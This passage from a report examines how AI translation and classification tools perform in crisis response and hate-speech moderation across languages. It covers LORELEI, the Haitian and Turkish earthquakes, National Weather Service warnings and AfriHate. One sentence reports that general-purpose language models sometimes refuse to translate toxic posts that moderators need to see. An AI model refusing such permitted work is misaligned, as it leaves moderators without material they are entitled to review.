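The software had a precision of 60.2% and a recall of 72.0%, for an F1 of 0.66. It assigned the right type to 70.5% of the needs it found. If each message counts once, the results look roughly like this:

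| Outcome | Messages |
|---|---|
| Needs found, with the right type | 169 |
| Needs found, with the wrong type | 70 |
| Needs missed | 93 |
| False alarms | 158 |

Only about half of the messages that described a need led to a correct alert, yet Tzoukermann and colleagues report that the organisers identified every disaster situation in the exercise. This is possible if several messages described the same fire, because the software only had to detect one of them. That works well for a wildfire that a whole village can see, but not for the woman on the roof in the earlier example, who is the only person posting about her street.

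Tzoukermann and colleagues consider scores above 50% good enough for real use, but they don't explain how they chose that figure. The right threshold surely depends on who reads the alerts. A team with time to check each one can tolerate 158 false alarms, but a team with two boats may not be able to.

Classifiers can also fail on a new kind of disaster. A classifier trained only on posts about earthquakes and floods has no category for wildfires and has learned little of the vocabulary used to describe them. LORELEI's list of situations did not include wildfires before the Montenegro exercise, and the researchers added them in 24 hours. This is encouraging, but without a separate score for the wildfire messages, we can't tell how well the new category worked.

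### Which languages have crisis data

Researchers without DARPA's budget mostly train on public collections of labelled tweets, which are heavily English. Kraft and Usbeck (2022) remark in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media* that crisis datasets in other languages "are not easily found". HumAID, one of the largest crisis datasets, has about 77,000 labelled tweets from 19 disasters, including earthquakes in Ecuador, Italy and Mexico, but all of the tweets are in English. The tweets in CrisisMMD, the dataset that Verma and colleagues translated, are also all in English.

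A classifier trained on English tweets about an earthquake in Ecuador has learned mostly from people who were watching, donating or reporting the news. Most people trapped under the rubble would have written in Spanish. Translating the English tweets into Spanish doesn't solve this problem, because the training data still comes from the same people.

LORELEI's own data is the main exception. Tracey and Strassel describe collections in 31 languages besides English, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali, Swahili, Tamil and Yoruba. The target for each of the 24 preparation languages was 25,000 words labelled with situation frames. That is only slightly more text than a thousand tweets contain, and some of it comes from news reports and blogs.

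The choice of languages also shows how hard it is to predict where the next disaster will happen. The list includes Turkish, and Türkiye had its worst earthquake in decades in 2023. It omits Haitian Kreyòl and Burmese, and a major earthquake hit Myanmar in March 2025.

Even LORELEI kept to the usual languages, English and Spanish, when it added a trial task in 2019 on detecting fear, anger and other feelings in crisis reports. Martinez and colleagues trained their systems on 76 English documents and 47 Spanish ones. They translated the Spanish with Microsoft's translator and analyzed it in English. They suggest that the same method would extend easily to other languages, but this is true only where the translator is good.

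The main effect on working projects is delay. In *Ensuring the Inclusive Use of Natural Language Processing in the Global Response*, Luccioni, Hoffmann Pham and colleagues (2021) estimate that a simple system for spotting Covid-19 misinformation takes a few days to set up in English or French but can take many months in an underrepresented language. They knew of no such tool deployed for a low-resource language during the pandemic.

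That estimate is from 2021, and the work has become much easier since. LORELEI's teams needed a native speaker to label examples, whereas a relief organisation in 2026 can give a general language model a list of needs and ask it to sort the messages. Piccolo and colleagues found this approach about as good as training on labelled examples for classifying emotion in five European languages. Some languages still lag behind. In 2026, *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* found very poor results for Tigrinya, which was one of LORELEI's surprise languages in 2017.

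Systems can overlook disasters for reasons other than language. Some detect a disaster by a sudden burst of tweets from one area. Kraft and Usbeck point out that people in wealthier areas tweet more, so these systems may detect a flood in a rich district and miss the same flood in a poor one, even if everyone writes in English.

In many places, requests for help never appear on social media. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of households in the developing world have a radio. During the pandemic, UN researchers in Uganda recorded radio broadcasts, turned the speech into text and searched it for talk of outbreaks and overstretched clinics. This method includes people who don't write online, but it adds another source of error because speech recognition garbles unfamiliar words. Spanish speakers' "Covid" came out as "Koby" or "cobi", and a search for the correct spelling would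 have missed both.

### Türkiye, February 2023

The earthquakes of 6 February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Türkiye and Syria. Within hours, volunteer programmers in Türkiye began building Afet Harita ("disaster map"), a website that collected requests for help from social media and put them on a map for rescuers. Many people had posted screenshots of a message with their address, so the software first had to read the text in the pictures. It then used language models to pick out the address and the kind of help the person wanted.

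This was much closer to the automatic system that people had imagined after Haiti. It could be built so quickly because the programmers spoke Turkish and language models pretrained on Turkish already existed. In Haiti, Microsoft had needed most of a week to produce even a rough translation. But the Turkish tools still depended on people being able to post, and on 8 February, while people were still alive under the rubble, internet providers in Türkiye restricted access to Twitter for several hours.

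### Whether missed messages delay aid

Lower scores in some languages don't by themselves show that people who write in those languages wait longer for help. Neither Verma and colleagues nor LORELEI's evaluators followed requests until help arrived. A direct test would need to do that for enough requests in each of two languages to compare waiting times.

The closest thing to a measurement of the delay comes from Haiti. The volunteers who spoke Kreyòl typically took under five minutes to translate, sort and locate a message. The students in Boston, who didn't speak it, worked from the finished translations and still took a median of more than four hours to place a message on their map. Their locations were about as accurate as the volunteers'. They were slower partly because they had to search for places that a Haitian would recognise at once, such as "Okap", a common name for Cap-Haïtien,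 and because they couldn't easily phone the sender.

A four-hour delay could kill someone who is bleeding. This one probably didn't hold up much aid, because the responders got the volunteers' version directly, without waiting for the map. But the delay gives some idea of what would have happened without the Kreyòl speakers.

Other delays in Haiti had little to do with language. A rescue team leader told Dugdale and colleagues how some texts had reached the team. A person in Haiti texted relatives in the United States, who spoke to a senator, who contacted the State Department. The department passed the message to the embassy in Haiti, which gave it to the American rescuers, who shared it with the team. Software that read Kreyòl perfectly would have helped only if people in Haiti had also had a more direct way to reach rescuers.

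Responders also have to be able to act on what they read. The organisers of Mission 4636 knew of no case in which anyone delivered aid to a group of fewer than 1,000 people who had asked only for food. If a classifier had missed such a request, it would have counted as an error but would not have changed the official response. But two of the volunteers were able to respond to messages from groups of about 200 people because they understood them. They tried to direct the groups to food and, when that failed, sent them their own money.

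## Translating warnings and judging urgency

When software mistranslates a warning, everyone who relies on that translation gets the same wrong instruction, whereas a mistranslated request for help may delay help for one family. Warnings also need to be translated out of the authorities' language, which is often English, and most systems translate out of English less well than into it.

### How an alert reaches the public

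When a river in the United States is about to flood, a forecaster at the National Weather Service writes a warning in English that describes the danger, the area, the time and what people should do. The warning then goes out mainly through Wireless Emergency Alerts, which are short messages on mobile phones, and the Emergency Alert System, which carries messages on radio and television.

About 26 million people in the United States have a limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office. The National Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but most of its radio and television messages only in English. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities also sent most of their alerts, which may include evacuation orders, only in English.

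The weather service's Spanish phone alerts use templates rather than AI. Its systems rely on ASCII, an old character set that has no accented letters or Chinese characters, so the templates use standard wording that avoids the missing characters. Translators can check a template long before an emergency. From 2028, phone companies will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages.

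### Small errors in fluent sentences

Suppose a warning reads, "Do not cross the bridge on Mill Road after 6 pm. Go to the school on the hill and wait." If a translation leaves out "not", it will still read well, but people could die from following it.

Such a mistake barely changes standard measures of translation quality. Translation edit rate, for example, is the number of changes needed to turn a translation into a reference version, divided by the number of words in the reference. The warning has 20 words and the translation needs one change, so the rate is 5%. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), an account of the weather service's translation program, lists any rate under 30% as good.

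The same measure can also give a correct translation a bad score. To check its translations, the weather service has a second model translate them back into English and compares the result with the original. "Tropical Weather Outlook" became the Spanish phrase that human translators use, but came back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". Restoring the three-word original takes six changes, a rate of 200%. The French version differed from the human translators' choice but came back as "Tropical weather forecast", a rate of 33%. Longer texts give less extreme results.

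Literal translation failed in Saragosa, Texas, where a tornado in 1987 killed or injured 151 of the town's 183 residents. The only Spanish-language radio station broadcast the official warning, but the University of Illinois News Bureau reports that the message didn't get through because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. Presumably this means that none of the Spanish words for a warning conveyed the weather service's distinction between a "watch", when a tornado is possible, and a "warning", when one is about to strike.

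Absurd translation errors are less dangerous because readers notice them and are unlikely to act on them. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted in Spanish about *marejada ciclónica*, or storm surge. Facebook automatically translated the term for English speakers as "cyclonic dizziness". Some readers were alarmed, and others made jokes.

### Translating out of English

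In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested translation in both directions between English and 30 other languages. For each language, they used about 2,000 sentences on Covid-19 from sources such as news reports, medical papers and Wikipedia, and compared the models' output with human translations. They chose four open models because a relief organisation can run them on its own computers when the internet is down. Their main measure was spBLEU, a version of BLEU that is fairer to languages with long words because it compares pieces of words instead of whole words.

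Three of the four models translated worse out of English than into it. Meta's NLLB-200 averaged 32.4 out of English and 41.4 into it, Cohere's Aya-101 averaged 22.4 and 33.4, and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2 averaged 7.4 and 14.2. X-ALMA, a translation model, did better out of English, averaging 16.6 compared with 10.0 into it.

The table gives Aya-101's scores for some of the languages.

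| Language | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Indonesian | 42.9 | 46.1 |
| Hindi | 29.6 | 44.3 |
| Swahili | 29.6 | 38.5 |
| Hausa | 20.4 | 30.6 |
| Amharic | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| Ganda | 7.2 | 27.5 |
| Tigrinya | 4.7 | 26.7 |

As a rule of thumb, Ticona and Anastasopoulos treat scores under 20 as a sign of substantial information loss and scores above 50 as suitable for communicating with the public. By that standard, Aya-101 wasn't good enough to write public warnings in any of the 30 languages. The standard may be too strict, since a correct translation can score under 50 by using different words from the reference. But different wording can't explain a score as low as Tigrinya's 4.7. A responder using this model might get the gist of a message in Tigrinya but be unable to send an intelligible reply.

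Some of the other models' scores look wrong. NLLB-200 scores 5.6 for translation into Latin American Spanish but 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde, which has far less text. It also scores 58.1 for Western Persian but 3.2 for Dari, although both are varieties of the same language. X-ALMA's results contain similar oddities. Some scores may have been matched to the wrong languages, which would make the individual figures unreliable but leave each model's average unchanged.

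The tests date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better. But Burkert and colleagues found that models released up to June 2026 still translated poorly into the languages with the least text.

### The same message, rated from "critical" to "not urgent"

Software can also rate how urgent a message is, so that people see the most serious ones first. To test this, Ticona and Anastasopoulos had ChatGPT write short disaster scenarios and selected 100 of them. They translated these into 29 languages with a small NLLB-200 model and asked Llama 3.2 to rate each version on a six-level scale. The table shows three of the four scenarios on which the ratings varied most.

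| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent |
| Rivers rising rapidly, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not urgent |
| Strong winds, possible minor damage | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent | No rating |

In only 14 of the 30 languages did the model give a usable rating to at least 80% of the scenarios.

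Eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, also rated the scenarios, half in English and half in their own language. Their ratings were much more consistent across languages than the model's. The size of the difference is unclear because the paper's text and its chart of rating changes are inconsistent about which figures belong to the students and which to the model.

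Bad translation explains some of the model's inconsistency, because the model was not always rating the same message. The Chinese version of the gas leak message describes an "atmosphere leak", and the Marathi and Amharic versions of the message about winds leave out the original's request for help with securing loose objects and trimming trees.

The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 also judged urgency poorly in English, rating winds that might cause minor damage as more urgent than rapidly rising rivers. The experiment is a good reason not to let such a small model decide which messages people read first, but we can infer little from it about the leading models of 2026. An organisation that wants to run a model on a laptop in a disaster zone may still be choosing among small ones.

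### Writing warnings directly in each language

Instead of translating an English warning, software could write one in the reader's language from a description of the event. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) presents a training set for this, with 1,000 pairs of an event and a warning in each of English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian.

A language model wrote the English warnings, following expert guidelines and US government safety advice. Two crisis communication specialists reviewed them. Native speakers then translated the warnings into the other four languages, sometimes by correcting a machine translation, and changed the emergency number from 911 to 112. The event descriptions are machine translations.

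Gonella and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 of the pairs and tested it on 100 events in each language. With the most predictable wording, which native speakers preferred in all five languages, its average BLEU score rose from 5.6 to 17.7. About half of that gain came from length, because BLEU penalizes short texts. Without the penalty, the score rose from 11.4 to 17.7. The model's warnings averaged 173 characters before fine-tuning and 295 after, compared with 304 for the reference warnings. The instructions had asked for a short message of at most 300 characters, so the shorter length wasn't an error.

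One native speaker per language also read the trained model's warnings for 50 events. When the prompt included official safety advice, the Bulgarian reader rejected all three versions of the warning for 13 of the events. Without the advice, the reader found an acceptable version for every event. The automatic scores did not reflect this difference, as they were almost the same for the two sets.

The readers compared the trained model's warnings only with each other, not with the untrained model's warnings or with machine translations of an English warning. The experiment therefore shows that training brought the wording closer to the references, but not that writing warnings directly in another language is safer than translating them from English.

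The method would cost little to extend. A thousand English warnings of this length come to roughly 45,000 words, perhaps a month's work for one translator. But the base model must already be able to handle the language, and for Tigrinya that requirement is harder to meet than the translation.

### The US National Weather Service

The weather service's office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, has communicated in English and Spanish since the mid-1960s. From 2014, volunteer teams of forecasters elsewhere in the agency translated into Spanish on top of their normal work. In 2021 the service began developing automatic translation, and it later hired Lilt, a Californian company.

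Lilt's model learned from the San Juan office's earlier translations. During the 2022 hurricane season, the model drafted each translation and a forecaster corrected it. Whenever the forecaster changed a word, the model revised the rest of the sentence. The system stored approved translations and reused them when the same English sentence came up again, as often happens in weather forecasts. By 2023, according to Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues, translating a public advisory on a tropical cyclone took five to seven minutes instead of 45 minutes to an hour.

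Specialists also checked the vocabulary. The San Juan forecasters had always called a thunderstorm a *tronada*, but the service found that Cubans and Mexicans didn't recognise the word, so it switched to *tormenta eléctrica*, which both groups understood. The service had consulted bilingual staff from different backgrounds, whereas a general-purpose translator might have chosen a suitable word by chance.

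The pilot's accuracy score, which reached 99%, measures how well the model predicted the forecaster's wording while the forecaster was correcting its translations. The public website publishes uncorrected translations, and Lilt's software doesn't calculate that score for them. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues don't report how often those translations contain a serious error.

MeriTalk reports that automatic translation takes about a minute. Each translation carries a disclaimer that it may contain errors and that "the English text is always the authorized version". This disclaimer is of little help to people who can't read English.

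The translations stopped at the beginning of April 2025, when Lilt's contract lapsed. Grist describes flash floods in Louisiana during the interruption. On 24 April the weather service's parent agency announced that translations would be back by 28 April (Eos, 2025).

The new contract was worth $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The new amount is around two cents a year for each person in the country with limited English. The contract left little room for improving the existing models and ruled out work on new languages before April 2026. The service requested no money for the project in the 2026 budget because it was waiting for guidance on President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language.

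The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page still describes its translation site as experimental. In December 2025, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the local forecast offices were taking part, and the site offered Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. It did not offer Arabic, Haitian Creole, Korean, Portuguese, Russian or Somali, which are also among the service's ten priority languages.

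Getting translated warnings to people may be a bigger problem than translating them accurately. The translations aren't on the service's main website or its local forecast pages. A Vietnamese speaker whose phone shows a flood warning in English has to know that a separate site exists and go through several menus to find the right page.

### What agencies chose to tweet

Twitter supported accents and Chinese characters, but US agencies still tweeted almost entirely in English. Majid and Spiro (2016), in *Crisis in a Foreign Language*, studied 544,598 tweets that 212 state and federal accounts involved in emergency work posted between 2010 and 2014. Software identified 6,891 of them, or 1.3%, as in another language.

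For each state, they calculated how many tweets would have been in other languages if the share had matched the population:

expected tweets = (people with limited English ÷ total population) × all tweets

| State | Limited English | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 19.7% | 2,246 | 103 |
| Texas | 14.4% | 1,201 | 208 |
| New York | 13.5% | 1,334 | 85 |
| Louisiana | 2.8% | 136 | 270 |
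| West Virginia | 0.8% | 25 | 118 |

Agencies posted more in English during some periods, but the number of tweets in other languages stayed flat, even during crises in areas where many people had limited English.

The true share of non-English tweets may be lower than 1.3%. Majid and Spiro checked 1,998 tweets by hand and found that the software had misidentified the language of 12 (0.6%). Since nearly all the tweets were in English, most of the errors were probably English tweets labeled as another language. If all of them were, nearly half of the 6,891 tweets labeled non-English would be in English. Such errors may be why West Virginia seems to do so well.

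Matching the population is also a strange target. A Spanish speaker in California who could read a fifth of the tweets would still miss most of the evacuation notices. One complete Spanish account would serve that person better, but Majid and Spiro found that the few Spanish accounts they mention, such as @FEMAespanol, often left out information from the English accounts or had broken links.

Agencies have more good translation tools now than they did in 2014. Software for Spanish was already good by 2024, yet state and local authorities were still sending most phone alerts only in English. Some lacked money or staff who could check a translation. In October 2026, the Daily Press article *Emergency agencies expand options for getting info to the public* reported that immigrant-rights advocates in Michigan still saw barriers.

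### A fast translation or none

Many people who receive an alert only in English use a phone app to translate it, ask a relative or read Facebook's translation, which produces errors like "cyclonic dizziness". An official machine translation therefore has to be better than these alternatives, which is a fairly low standard when the official system has a tested weather vocabulary.

The Baltimore Banner describes a family that ignored a tornado alert in English but took shelter when it came in Spanish. This is only one anecdote, but it's plausible that people are more likely to act on warnings they understand.

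The best argument against automatic translation is that readers can't spot a mistake in a fluent translation, and those who follow a wrong instruction may end up worse off than if they had received nothing. This risk depends on the language and on how much time there is to correct the translation. Forecasters usually have hours or days before a hurricane, so they can take five minutes to correct a Spanish advisory, but they may have only minutes before a tornado. Officials at two of the weather service's regional offices told GAO that AI was the only way to translate effectively in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive.

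For routine weather warnings in Spanish, a fast automatic translation seems clearly better than none. For Tigrinya or Ganda, the open models that Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested are too unreliable to use for instructions without checking the output. A safer option in those languages is a template that a native speaker approved months earlier, with only the place and time left to fill in. The template wouldn't include which road has flooded, so someone who speaks the language would still have to add that.

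## What narrows the gap

Templates work for warnings because the authorities choose the words. Nobody can do that for posts written by the public, so an organisation whose software handles a language badly has three main remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | What happens to a Hausa post |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | A translator into English and an English classifier | The classifier reads an English version |
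| Use one multilingual model | A model pretrained on some Hausa, plus an instruction or labelled posts | The model reads the Hausa |
| Collect posts and labels | Access to posts, and Hausa speakers to label them | It becomes an example for training or testing |

An organisation can combine them, and adding a post's photo can help with any of them, as it did in Verma and colleagues' experiment.

### Translating posts into English first

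An organisation can translate posts into English and use its existing English classifier, without labelling any data in the new language. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested this on toxic posts and comments in 17 languages. For each language, they compared the best pairing of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifiers that read the original text. The table gives some of the AUROC scores, where random guessing gets 0.5.

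| Language | Original text, ready-made classifier | Original text, classifier trained on similar posts | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none tested | 0.85 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | none tested | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | none tested | 0.44 |

Translation beat the ready-made classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat classifiers trained on similar posts in only three of seven. Four of the 13 wins mean little, because in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu both methods did worse than guessing. Each of those languages had more than 5,000 posts, so a fault in the data is a more likely explanation than chance. Excluding the six languages where every method scored below 0.5, translation beat the ready-made classifiers in nine of ten.

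The comparison is somewhat biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues could pick the best of many pairings but often had only one or two classifiers for the original text. When they used the same classifier for translated and original text, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

General-purpose language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic posts, which are the ones a moderator needs to see. Bell and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation, and it refused less often in all 17 languages. Classification improved in 11 of them, mostly those with plenty of available text.

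Translation can also remove the evidence a classifier needs. *AfriHate*, the collection of African-language tweets, includes an Oromo tweet that native speakers labelled abusive. Its English translation reads, "This is a suction cup that relies on Burst? Some kind of dirty". That gives an English classifier almost no evidence of abuse. Another tweet opens with "he said" in English and then, in Twi, calls members of an ethnic group animals. Software that misidentified it as English might not translate it.

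Even a fluent translation can fail to convey an insult. One isiXhosa tweet tells someone that they don't know which way the church door faces and never went to Sunday school. Native speakers labelled it hateful, but in English it could be read as teasing.

Slang is common enough for this to matter. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) found slang or newly coined words in 619 of 1,183 longer posts. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through a series of languages. Informal text scored 63.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 71.3 for scientific abstracts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, handled informal text as well as other text, but its score fell from 91.0 in high-resource languages to 75.4 in African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Classifying posts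 requires translation only into English, which is usually the easier direction, so these scores probably overstate the problem.

Better translation doesn't always help. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) describes an attempt to classify attitudes to language in Luxembourgish news comments. Translating the comments helped only a little, and correcting the translations by hand didn't improve the results further. The study favours keeping the original text.

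### Whether translation helps most where data is scarcest

Bell and colleagues found that translation helped more in languages with more text. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they gave DeepSeek-V3.1 exam questions. Translating the questions into English raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 61.6% in Yoruba and from 71.7% to 79.2% in Swahili. In Chinese, Spanish, German and Hindi, the change was never more than 1.3 points.

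Both results make sense if we think of translation as a trade:

gain = benefit of working in English − loss in translation

For a large model, translating text from a high-resource language into English brings little benefit and little loss. With a low-resource language both can be large, and translation helps only if the benefit is larger. The loss is small in Wu and colleagues' test because the questions were first written in English, so translating them back roughly restores the originals, which can't happen with a tweet written in Yoruba. The benefit is also shrinking, because the strongest models now answer questions like those in the test almost as well in Yoruba as in English.

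How much translation helps also depends on the task. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, found that translation suited tasks that need reasoning, while multilingual models did better at simpler ones such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Fact-checking is closer to reasoning. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on claims that were nearly all false. Translation raised its accuracy from 25% to 64% in Greek and from 18% to 51% in Romanian, compared with 80% on English claims. Qwen 2.5 7B, a stronger multilingual model, gained only 4 points in Greek and 8 in Romanian.

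### How many labelled posts a multilingual model needs

A multilingual model processes the original post, which avoids translation errors, and it can reuse what it learned from English. The easiest way to use one is to write an instruction, which worked well for emotion in tests by Piccolo and colleagues. For hate speech, fine-tuning still helps small models. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters clearly outperformed the same model given only an instruction.

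Adding a few labelled examples to the instruction has mixed results. That model's developers couldn't find any set of examples that helped, but 20 examples raised GPT-4o's average F1 on *AfriHate* from 62.7 to 71.7.

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how many labels fine-tuning requires. They trained models on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in five languages, with ten random samples of each size. The single-language models were fine-tuned only on those posts, while the multilingual models were first fine-tuned on 20,000 labelled English texts. The table shows average F1 scores for the single-language models and for multilingual models that started with one of three English datasets.

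| Language | 20 posts, no English labels | 20 posts, English first | 200 posts, no English labels | 200 posts, English first | 2,000 posts, no English labels | 2,000 posts, English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Italian | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
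| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

English labels help a lot when there are only 20 labelled posts in the target language, but hardly at all when there are 200. With 2,000, models trained without English labels do as well or slightly better. A later replication, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), found a similar pattern.

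Röttger and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores, where N is the number of labelled posts:

F1 = a + b ln N

For the Spanish single-language model, b is 0.079, so doubling the number of posts adds 0.079 × ln 2, or about 0.055, to F1. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 posts should therefore help as much as going from 10 to 20, but it takes a hundred times as many additional posts. The measured gains shrink even faster. The curve predicts a gain of 0.18 for every tenfold increase, but F1 rose by 0.22 between 20 and 200 posts and by 0.12 between 200 and 2,000.

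A few hundred posts are enough only if future posts resemble them. Röttger and colleagues also tested the models on HateCheck's short posts, which cover many kinds of hate. With 2,000 Italian posts, the model trained first on English scored 0.75 and the one without English scored 0.48. In Arabic, the model trained first on English scored 0.60 with 20 Arabic posts but 0.31 with 2,000. The Arabic posts came from keyword searches about conflict between Islamic sects, so the model was learning that narrow topic and getting worse at recognising other kinds of hate. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small batch first, then checking how much more labelling would help, and collecting posts in several ways.

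Newer models still benefit from labeled data in the target language. When Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on English hate speech, its F1 was 0.78 in French, 0.74 in Spanish and 0.69 in German. Fine-tuning on posts in the target language instead gave at least 0.90 in all three. Models detected slurs and death threats well even when trained on an unrelated language, but they often missed sarcasm and historical allusions. For example, a model trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post that used the story of an emperor's ruin to disparage women. Training on Korean worked much better on such posts.

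### AfriHate and labels from native speakers

*AfriHate* contains about 90,000 tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya and Yoruba. Twitter's search tool supported only two of the languages, so the team searched by keyword, location and account. To find more keywords, they asked influencers to have their followers submit insults through an anonymous form.

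Interpreting some keywords takes local knowledge. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it returned many harmless tweets. In *AfriHate*, people who knew both uses could judge each tweet. A dataset translated from English would not contain the word at all.

The usual crowdsourcing sites had no annotators for these languages. The team recruited and trained between 3 and 11 native speakers per language, with another native speaker checking quality. Three or four people labelled most tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority label won. The team measured agreement with a version of kappa:

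κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With three categories, two annotators would agree by chance on one third of tweets. Kappa ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and isiZulu, so they actually agreed on about 64% to 87%.

The team fine-tuned an Africa-focused multilingual model on all 15 languages and compared it with GPT-4o prompted with 20 examples. The table gives the average F1 over the three categories and the F1 for hateful tweets alone.

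| Language | Fine-tuned, average | GPT-4o, average | Fine-tuned, hateful | GPT-4o, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| isiZulu | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Amharic | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Tigrinya | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Somali | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Yoruba | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Across all 15 languages, the fine-tuned model averages 0.74 and GPT-4o averages 0.68. The paper's headline score for the fine-tuned model is higher, at 78.16 out of 100, apparently because it gives more weight to common categories. This weighting hides the model's failure in Yoruba, where only 150 of 4,879 tweets were hateful and the model found very few of them.

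IsiZulu had only 147 hateful examples, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Nearly all of the isiZulu examples targeted people's ethnicity, which gave the model less variety to learn. The model may also have learned from isiXhosa, a closely related language. Training on all the languages together raised the isiZulu score for hateful tweets from 0.69 to 0.80.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a leading model of late 2026 might close or reverse the gap. Anyone can test this, because the team published the tweets, the word lists and each annotator's labels. But as in most research datasets, hate is far more common in this one than on a real platform (58% of the Tigrinya tweets), so the scores don't predict how many false alarms a moderator would see. The team says that models trained on the data should not be used to remove posts automatically, and that speakers of the language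 should check the results.

Translated datasets also keep the subjects of the original, as happened with Verma and colleagues' American headlines. *Small Wins Big* (2026) used English sarcasm translated into a mix of Hindi and English. Its examples mention American airport security staff, and some of the mixed sentences are unlike anything people would write.

### Changes in how researchers and companies work

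Naming the language a paper studies, as the Bender Rule requires, takes almost no effort. Work on a single language should also be easier to publish if reviewers judge each paper against its stated scope. But nobody has shown that either change improves a classifier.

Shared data narrows the gap more directly. In May 2022, Röttger and colleagues found 53 English datasets in the largest public list of hate speech data, and 57 in 24 other languages combined. Other groups can build on a published dataset. For example, *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) used *AfriHate*, along with emotion data in 17 African languages, to test models adapted to African social media.

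Narrowing the gap depends on access to posts. *AfriHate* used a free service that let academics collect up to ten million tweets a month, which Twitter has since withdrawn. Nicholas and Bhatia recommend that funders support research communities for particular languages, so that the same people can collect data, train models and build applications. They also want companies to disclose which languages they use their models in. The EU's transparency rules now require some of this disclosure, but only for EU languages.

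### The commitment of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations signed a joint commitment on AI and language. The signatories listed in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, Masakhane and Senegal's digital ministry, but not Meta, X or TikTok.

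The goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. The signatories intend to build open data, track progress with benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect privacy and consent. They promise to report on their progress.

Neither the announcement nor the commitment itself, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, gives a budget. Signatories are to contribute their own resources, and they will work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. The text doesn't oblige any member to spend a particular amount, though individual members may well spend a great deal.

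There is also no way yet to tell whether they have succeeded. The commitment doesn't list the languages, give a starting level or define how well a tool has to work before someone counts as able to use it. The cost could depend heavily on which languages are chosen. The four lowest of Joshi and colleagues' 2020 classes have 3.4 billion speakers in total. The top 47 of those languages cover 1.4 billion people, while the last billion speak more than 2,000 languages. A coalition could therefore report large speaker totals for years without reaching most of the languages.

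The commitment is also about people using AI tools, not platforms moderating posts. Open Hausa recordings and text would help with both, but platforms would still have to use them.

### Choosing a remedy

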